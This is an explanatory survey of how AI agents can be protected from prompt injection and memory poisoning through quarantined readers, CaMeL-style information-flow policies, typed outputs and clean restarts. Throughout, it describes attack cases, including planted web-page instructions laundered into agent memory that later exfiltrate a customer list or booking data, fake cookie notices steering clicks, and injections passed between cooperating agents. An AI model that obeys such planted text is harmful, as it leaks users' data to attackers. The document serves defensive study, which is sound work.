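# Protecting an AI system's memory and reasoning from contaminated inputs: quarantine, blind evaluation and clean restarts

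## How does untrusted text get into an AI system, and how long does it stay?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it a task, carries out the tool calls it produces (a web search, a file to open, an email to send) and feeds the results back until the model gives a final answer. Much of what comes back is untrusted input, meaning text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered, or a claim that nobody has checked. Examples include web pages, incoming emails, shared documents and a user's unsupported assertion that a supplier has changed its bank account. Contamination occurs when false or hostile untrusted input goes on influencing the system's outputs or its stored state. How well a countermeasure works depends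 on how the text reaches the model and where it stays afterwards.

### How a harness builds a context

A language model does not retain anything from the previous step of a task, so the harness has to put whatever the model needs for the next step into its context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it produces an output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The context begins as a list: a system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, general instructions, a description of the files and network access open to the agent, any standing instructions from the user, the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. Each message has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The model then produces either a final answer or a request for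 a tool. If it produces a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the list and sends the whole list to the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

Each new list starts with an exact copy of the old one, so a web page that the agent opened in the third round is still in the model's input in the thirtieth round and when the user types the next request.

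Many agents also have long-term memory, meaning notes or records that the system keeps after a session ends and reads in later ones. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, shows one arrangement. The model writes files to a memory folder, and Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to look in that folder first. The old notes then enter the new context alongside everything else.

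### Why the model has no firm boundary between orders and information

Database software once had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from treating the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this kind of protection can't be built into a language model, because the model doesn't separate instructions from data internally. It processes both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A job applicant may therefore get approved by hiding a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve the application.

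Role tags are supposed to supply the missing boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much they affect the way a model represents roles internally. The researchers wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the tags of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tags surrounded a given token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening. When the tags were correct, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an 85% average probability of being the model's own reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. With the entire conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" was 2%. The model was identifying the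 role from the style of the passage, which an attacker can control.

The gardening conversation is a single case from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a second test suggests a cause. When the researchers reworded hostile passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

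*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to work out what this weakness means for software that reads outside material. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that a stranger could steer someone else's assistant, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing text where the assistant was likely to retrieve it, and they called this indirect prompt injection. Many writers now just say "prompt injection" when a model reads material containing a hidden instruction and follows it as if it came from the user.

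Developers lower the risk by training models to ignore such instructions and by running filters that look for them. But an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways, and a model that has learned to recognise known attacks may miss a new one. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. David C concludes that designers should assume some risk of prompt injection will remain whatever precautions they take, and that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

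### The backup note

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent can also take notes. An assistant comparing backup services for a small company opens a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The assistant doesn't send the list, but after finishing the comparison it saves a note in its own words that includes the instruction along with the useful material. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups, and the assistant recalls the note and sends out the customer list.

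On the day of the leak, there is no hostile page. The user has asked an ordinary question, and the note reads like any other note by the assistant. Louck calls this laundering, because the assistant's paraphrase has erased the sign that the content came from a stranger. A defence therefore has to rely on something other than the note's wording. Schneider (2026), a security consultant, makes a related point about timing in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*. Someone monitoring only one session would miss part of the attack, because the agent reads the page and writes a summary in the first session but consults its memory in a later one.

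### Instructions, falsehoods and accidents

The page in Louck's case contained an instruction, but a page can do damage without one. Suppose it had falsely stated that a competing service lost its customers' data last spring. The assistant could record this as a finding and weeks later advise against the competitor. A filter that searches for commands would miss the claim because it doesn't contain one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false assertions got past the content screening under test. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily could recover accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence from them, which is a difficult trade-off for an assistant whose job is to read the web.

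Contamination can also happen without an attacker. The assistant may misread a price table and save the wrong figure, or record a user's guess as fact. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. The claim sometimes appeared in the agent's stored notes with more certainty than the user had expressed. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less, so the notes accounted for at least part of that reliance. Greshake and colleagues mention an early case from 2023 in which separate search chatbots cited one another's mistakes with no adversary involved.

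Security research focuses mostly on planted instructions, and some defenses stop only those. Teaching a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not protect it from a false statistic. Taking tools away from the component that reads web pages would prevent it from sending out the customer list, but the invented story about the competitor could still end up in the recommendation. Even a perfect record of who wrote each sentence would not reveal the misread price, because the assistant wrote that sentence itself.

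### Where contamination stays

Text from one session can affect another only if it leaves behind state that the harness later loads. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) formalizes this condition and lists the places where state can survive: agent memories, searchable document stores, files in the agent's workspace, databases, and data in connected applications. The harness loads some of this state in every session and the rest only when a search or tool call fetches it, so a hostile note can sit unread for months.

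The current context is the shortest-lived of these places. Hostile text normally stays there until the session ends, though long tasks overflow the space available and the harness then has to make room. One method, tool-result clearing, replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and leaves everything else alone. In a worked example by He, an agent read eight long reviews of organisms used in research on ageing. By the end, clearing had removed seven of them from the context, while the agent's notes on them remained. Applied to the backup case, clearing would delete the hostile page and keep whatever the assistant had written about it. (Telling the model to disregard that material is not a reliable substitute for removing it.)

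The other method is compaction, in which a model-written summary replaces older parts of the conversation. According to He, compaction combines user messages, tool results and earlier summaries into one new summary. Unless the summary records who said what, text from a web page looks the same as text from the user. Since the model writes each summary partly from the last, a stray instruction can last as long as the task. Outsiders may be unable to check for one, because Bolin explains that Codex first used a readable summary and later moved to a version whose central item is encrypted.

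Long-term memory carries contamination from one session into the next. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for deliberately planting false or hostile content in memory to affect later sessions. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the whole attack on a travel-booking assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. When its memory feature is on, the service has a model summarise each session, stores the summary, and inserts it into the system instructions of later sessions. A user gave the assistant a link to a hostile page. The assistant behaved normally, but the page's planted instructions ended up in the session summary. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and silently sent the user's booking information to an outside server. Developers can set the service to keep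 these summaries for up to 365 days.

Storing the text also gave it more authority. It entered as tool output, which the model should treat as information and never as instructions, and returned as part of the system instructions, which take priority over the user's. Unit 42 ran the test without Amazon's optional guardrails, and Amazon's representatives replied that turning them on would easily deal with the attack. The test therefore shows that untrusted text can take this path, but gives little evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a protected system.

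A poisoned memory can corrupt a task without the user noticing. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of attacks that carry over between sessions, includes a case where the user asks for a routine expense summary and gets a complete one, but with the payee changed from Northstar Travel to Harbor Clearing.

Deleting the bad entry may not remove its effects. Lin and colleagues point out that copies of a memory, and material derived from it, can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores that several agents share. They describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which agents distilled their experience into reusable procedures. Removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every later procedure derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

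Files that an agent writes while working, such as reports, code and to-do lists, usually have no expiry date, and controls on the official memory feature may not cover them. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals and then disabled the memory interface. Some of the agents still passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

Untrusted text can also spread through other agents, with no obvious limit on how long it stays, because each recipient can store a copy and pass it on. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from one user to the next. Researchers have since built self-copying messages that travel between AI email assistants, as Lin and colleagues recount, and have simulated similar spread among up to a million agents. Cleaning up afterwards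 requires knowing where the text came from. In Schneider's example, an agent summarises several weeks of email without tracking sources. If it then starts to misbehave, nobody may be able to work out which message was responsible.

### Four families of measure

Engineers limit contamination in four main ways. Under quarantine, only a component that has no tools handles untrusted input, and the harness restricts that component's output. Controls on long-term memory limit what an agent may store and later act on, often using provenance labels, which the harness attaches to data to record where it came from. Blind evaluation withholds chosen information, such as an author's explanation of their work, from the person or model judging the work. A clean restart continues a task in a new context without the earlier conversation. A restart alone would not have protected the company in the backup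 case, because the new session would have loaded the note from long-term memory.

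## Can the part that acts be kept from reading untrusted text?

The assistant in Louck's backup case leaked the customer list because the same model read a stranger's web page and could send email. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing access that the outsider doesn't have. Quarantine assigns reading the page and sending email to separate components, and the one that sends email never receives the page's text.

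### The Dual LLM pattern

The best-known version of this split comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. When he wrote *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), the main safeguard was to make the user approve every risky action, and he expected users to start clicking "OK" without reading. In his alternative, a privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and carries results between the two models.

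Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email and names the result `VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `VAR2`. The privileged model writes a message to the user containing the name `VAR2`, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the message. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, that order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

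The protection works only if the controller never passes free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one, because a hijacked quarantined model could write a new injection into its summary. Willison made one exception, for answers that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user remains a target because the summary is shown to them directly. A hijacked reading model could persuade the user to paste private data into a stranger's website, or produce a link or image whose web address leaks the data. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites.

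### A safe plan with a poisoned value

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind, pointed out a further gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism and went through their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the assistant would work like this:

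1. The privileged model requests the meeting notes, and the controller stores them as `notes`.
2. The quarantined model reads `notes` and returns the document's name and Bob's address, which the controller stores as `doc_name` and `address`.
3. The controller fetches the file that `doc_name` refers to and stores it as `document`.
4. The controller sends `document` to `address`.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes that gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model never reads that line. Its plan is the one the user wanted, which is to find the notes, fetch the document and send it, but the document goes to the attacker.

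Computer scientists distinguish a program's control flow (which operations run, and in what order) from its data flow (which values pass from one operation to the next). The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow.

### How CaMeL checks where a value may go

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. For Bob's document, a simplified program might be:

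```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
doc_name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` is a call to the quarantined model. A custom interpreter, which is software that carries out the program step by step, runs the tools and stores the values, much as the controller did. Unlike the controller, it also attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these labels, one for the value's sources and one for who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so `address` is labelled as coming from the meeting notes. This is called information-flow tracking.

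Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. This check doesn't require a model to recognise the attack. Suppose the document's permitted readers are the user and Bob. When the program reaches its last line with the attacker's address, the policy blocks the email because the recipient isn't a permitted reader, or the assistant asks the user to approve the unfamiliar address.

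The same policy can also block a legitimate request. Bob's real address came from the notes too, so a policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources will stop the email unless the system has his address from somewhere else, such as the user's contacts. The policy also doesn't check whether the notes name the right document. An attacker who changes the document name in the notes can make the assistant send Bob a different file, as long as Bob has permission to read it.

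CaMeL also has a privacy benefit, because a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the untrusted text while the company that runs the privileged model receives only the user's request. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison reports that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users tire of approval requests, and that they say CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Google has since named CaMeL as a partial inspiration for the model that approves actions in its Chrome browser.

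CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, which can be late. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. An agent might spend a long time analysing an alert, only for CaMeL to block the disconnection at the end because the program never requested approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states and steps, then uses a standard verification tool to test rules such as

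AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

where AG means "in every state, on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the tool produces that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank account and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Pairing each task with every attacker goal from the same setting gives 949 attacks. The researchers plant an instruction in the data that a tool returns, run the agent on a user task, and record whether it completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate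 is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can be easier to achieve than it looks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 attacks in the banking setting by what it would take to stop them. In 97 cases, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so any design that plans before it reads untrusted text should stop it, and only the other 47 attacks test labels and policies.

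The standard attacks now also rarely work against the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran all 949 attacks against five models without CaMeL. They found attack success rates of 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They warn that the last figure does not show immunity, because people who adapted their attacks to the target in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

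### AgentSys: letting the planner read a little

A planner that never learns what its tools found can't adjust its plan to those findings. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this restriction. The paper first measures the harm from leaving tool outputs in an agent's context. Hostile text that arrived earlier could influence more of the agent's decisions. In AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls and no defence, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the text arrived with the first tool result, 15.38% with the second and 5.88% with the third.

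In AgentSys, the main agent must specify what data it wants back before a tool runs, such as a list of colleagues' names and email addresses. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker agent, whose separate context contains neither the main agent's history nor the user's request. The worker extracts the requested fields and returns them in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The harness then discards the worker's context and adds the returned fields to the main agent's context.

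The main agent therefore reads values taken from untrusted text, which the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL forbid. It accepts any reply that is a readable JSON object, although Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as "schema-validated". The list of requested fields only guides the worker, so a field for a person's name could contain an instruction.

Workers can call further tools, so AgentSys adds two safeguards. When a worker tries to use a tool with outside effects, such as sending or buying something, a separate model called the validator checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives the request and a record of the tool calls, but never the tools' outputs. If it rejects the call, another model, the sanitiser, deletes anything in the tool output that resembles an instruction, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

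Wen and colleagues tested each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran CaMeL for comparison:

| System | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% | 0.82 million |
| Isolated workers only | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% | not given |
| Validator and sanitiser only | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% | not given |
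| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0% | 6.09 million |

Isolation accounted for most of the security improvement, but on its own it lowered task completion by about seven points. Adding the validator and sanitiser reversed that loss by letting workers recover from contaminated outputs. The full system scored slightly higher on task completion than the undefended agent, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its shorter context. The difference is less than one task in 97, so it is safer to conclude only that AgentSys did no measurable harm to ordinary work. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, attacks on AgentSys succeeded 4.25% of the time.

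They also tried attacks designed specifically against AgentSys. Hand-written attacks meant to slip extra content into the returned fields raised the success rate to 1.43%. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the attack in response to failures, the rate reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking setting. These rates are far below the 30.66% measured without a defense, but they come from one small model, and AgentSys doesn't guarantee that a better attack won't succeed more often.

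### What separation costs

In the AgentSys comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Other teams have also found it slow. *ToolFence* (2026) timed 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, which averaged 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.31 seconds without a defence. It attributes the delay to the repeated model calls CaMeL makes to write and run its programs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 without a defence, and about 127,000 input tokens per task compared with 12,000. *CapLite* (2026), which concerns small models, matched CaMeL's task completion at less than a fifth of the cost. It also recorded 20 successes in 13,935 attacks on CaMeL, so CaMeL doesn't stop every attack in every test.

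All these papers propose rival defences, so their authors have a reason to make CaMeL look expensive. Still, the papers used different models, and all report that CaMeL multiplies the cost several times.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. They tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The team ran CaMeL without any policies, so policies can't explain the loss. Stronger models seem to be better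 at planning for results they haven't seen.

The policies account for another part, and better models may not reduce it. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times each. With policies off, it completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, both models dropped to 37.5%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 27 points, but the identical result suggests that the policies set the limit. Garby and colleagues also cite the TypeGuard team's results for its own system, which has similar policies. Its agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The TypeGuard team observed that many of the tasks require data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow.

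Garby and colleagues let the planner make exceptions openly. In their agent, Randori, the planner can "endorse" a particular untrusted value for a particular use, such as accepting a payee's details from a friend's website because the user asked for that. The planner must do this while writing the program, before any outside text can influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its policies on, and across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Without endorsement, completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Each endorsement is also a gap in the defence, and too many would let attacks through.

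### The guarantee covers actions, and says nothing about truth

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping an agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can supply the values that the plan uses. If the plan has conditional branches, untrusted data can also determine which branch runs.

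The policies would therefore not block the false claim about a competitor in the backup case, because no private data would be sent anywhere. The label would at least show that the claim came from a web page, which matters more if the system stores the claim as a note.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), including two of CaMeL's designers, adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on a site the attacker controlled. They call this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path that the plan already allows. Policies help little here because, although a rule can refer to a clear action such as "send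 email", the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that point.

Foerster and colleagues then tried two checks: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first model had found. The code comparison caught the fake notice in some kinds of advertisement and missed it in others. The second model couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks, and an attack that altered the pixels of an advertisement got past both checks. They point out that the attacker is still confined to actions in the plan. One deception is enough to steer a common step like closing a cookie notice, but steering a bank transfer would take several that fit together.

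Sometimes the user tells the agent to act on untrusted text. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues ran into the same case with CaMeL and treated it as outside the system's scope. Tracking where the payment details came from doesn't expose the attack, because they came from the file the user named. The agent would have to judge whether the contents looked suspicious, or the system would have to forbid payments based on files, which would also block the task when the file is genuine.

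### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works well for a request like "send Bob this document" but poorly for "deal with whatever is in my inbox". In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes only a tool's result revealed that another step was needed, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the substitution.

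A planner can defeat this separation by writing a program that follows whatever instructions it reads. One AgentDojo banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool. The plan still formally controlled every action, but the file's contents determined which tools ran, and two attacks succeeded this way.

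Foerster and colleagues argue that most tasks are more predictable than they seem, and that the planner can prepare for surprises in advance. They instructed it to organise each step as observe, verify and act. The quarantined model describes the screen and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as "is this the login page?", and the program picks a branch based on the answer. The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. On 60 computer tasks, this approach raised the number completed within three attempts from 11 to 35.

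The isolated agent still completes far fewer tasks than an undefended one. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% of performance retained uses the five-attempt result, which counts a task as done if any attempt worked. In practice, someone would have to know which attempt to keep. Foerster and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as planners improve, since the choice of planning model affected the results far more than the choice of model reading the screen.

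Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. They also adapted Fides, a Microsoft design in which the planner produces one step at a time without seeing the tools' outputs. Fides completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

### Leaks in the tracking and between agents

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the interpreter labelling every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found ways for information to pass from one value to another without its label. Suppose a flag starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the flag as secret, even though the "yes" reveals that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this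 kind of leak since the 1970s.

Secrets can also leak through the ordinary software around the interpreter, which retries when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the retry software doesn't carry labels. Each attempt can therefore leak one bit (a yes or no), and enough attempts can leak the whole secret.

To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, and used proof-checking software to prove that every program written in it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two inputs differ only in ways that an observer isn't allowed to know about, the observer can't use the results to tell them apart, except by noticing that a program failed to finish. Endorsement, which makes an exception to let untrusted data through, weakens the property for trust but doesn't also release secrets. Peters-Gill and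 colleagues reply that their version of CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so the second leak doesn't affect it. They accept that it inherits the first leak and that the interpreter needs fixing.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap, which opens when agents give each other tasks. They set up three agents, each running CaMeL: an orchestrator that took the user's request, an agent that queried a database, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the database contained a hidden instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text correctly, as data that their planners never saw. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator's requests as coming from its user, so its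 planner read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that some user request can cause it in almost any such group of agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data.

Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and a second for values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their labels and stay hidden from the receiving agent's planner. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. The design assumes that each agent starts fresh whenever another agent calls it. If an agent kept its conversation between calls, old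 tool outputs could enter the context of a later request.

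## What should the part that reads untrusted text be allowed to report?

A quarantined model is useful only if it can pass some information to the rest of the system. In the Dual LLM pattern, almost nothing reaches the planner, the model that decides what to do. AgentSys passes on short text fields, which could contain a planted instruction. Designers can also choose limits between these two, or stricter or looser than both.

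Suppose a company's purchasing assistant has to decide whether to order office chairs from a supplier the company has never used. A quarantined reader opens the supplier's website. It could report back in five ways, listed here from the most restricted to the least:

| Report | Example | What can reach the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened variable | The page's text, stored as `VAR1` | Only the name `VAR1` |
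| Number or fixed option | Delivery time: 14 days | A false value, but no sentence of the attacker's |
| Quotation with its source | "Certified since 2009", with the page address | Anything the page's author wrote, including an instruction |
| Free summary | A paragraph about the company | Anything, in wording that hides who wrote the original |
| Interpretive judgement | Reliable: yes | A conclusion without the grounds for it |

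A planner that receives only an unopened variable can't base a decision on what the page says. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a slightly looser arrangement proposed by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In its example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether the file is relevant. A hostile file may cause a false "yes" and be sent to accounts, but it can't change the answer for any other file.

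Ordinary software can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. A match proves that the reader didn't make the quotation up, but it may still be false, and it is still untrusted text. The harness should therefore keep quotations away from a planner that has tools, and instead show them to a person or compare them with a trusted record.

Summarizing untrusted text may not make it safe, because a hijacked reader could fill a free-form summary with new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a programming agent could instead read outside documentation as a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that even this is strict enough, because an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a function's name.

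The judgement comes last because the planner can't check it, even though "Reliable: yes" is shorter than any quotation and can't contain an instruction.

### Data types with no room for an instruction

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which the reader may send the planner only four types of data: integers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and enums, which are choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. An instruction needs words, and the reader cannot supply its own through any of these types, because the words in an enum are the designer's. Free text has to stay in a variable that the planner does not read.

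The reader can return several values at once. The design enforces the agreed format with structured outputs, a feature most model providers offer. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of any list, because numbers can stand for letters, and a long enough list could contain a sentence for the planner to decode.

The number of different reports that a format allows limits how finely an attacker can steer the planner. One yes/no answer has two outcomes, and ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Engineers usually measure this capacity in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Ten yes/no answers carry 10 bits, and one choice among five carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A 30-character name made from 26 letters and an underscore carries about 143 bits.

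An integer field needs a limited range as well as a type. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it carries about 3.5 bits. A standard 64-bit integer can hold eight letters of text, and a list of 100 such integers can hold 800.

The number of bits in a report determines how many different messages could get through, but not how much harm one message can do. For example, a single bit may decide whether the company pays a deposit.

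### Three rebuilt agents

Jacob and colleagues rebuilt three agents that can't do their jobs without learning something from untrusted text.

The shopping agent buys products in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the attacker writes customer reviews. For each review, the reader returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

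The scheduling agent arranges meetings by email, and the attacker is the person it is emailing. The reader turns the email thread into a list of time slots from a fixed set. The meeting description stays unread in a variable.

The bug-fixing agent repairs software in response to bug reports, which anyone can file. The reader returns the type of bug (from a list of about fifty), the expected size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of the suspicious code. Another model, which never sees the bug report, inspects those lines in a clean copy of the software and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks the best plan but returns only its number. The agent that writes the final repair receives the chosen plan and the reader's list of locations.

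| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, rebuilt | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each test used one fixed planted instruction, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The better reason to believe them is that the planted text cannot reach the model that acts.

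The shopping and scheduling agents had no measurable loss, because a few numbers or time slots gave the planner all it needed. The rebuilt bug fixer completed about a third fewer repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which often matter to the repair but can't be reduced to a category and a line number.

The scheduling agent also copies the stranger's description of the meeting into the user's calendar, which the planner reads. Unless the harness treats that description as untrusted from then on, it could reach the planner the next time the user arranges a meeting.

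### One false "yes"

Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their threat model, but it can still affect their shopping agent. The agent's support score is the judgement of a model that has read the review, so a dishonest reviewer can raise it with a convincing lie, without planting an instruction. Taking the median score limits the effect of one false review, but someone who posts more than half of the reviews can set the median.

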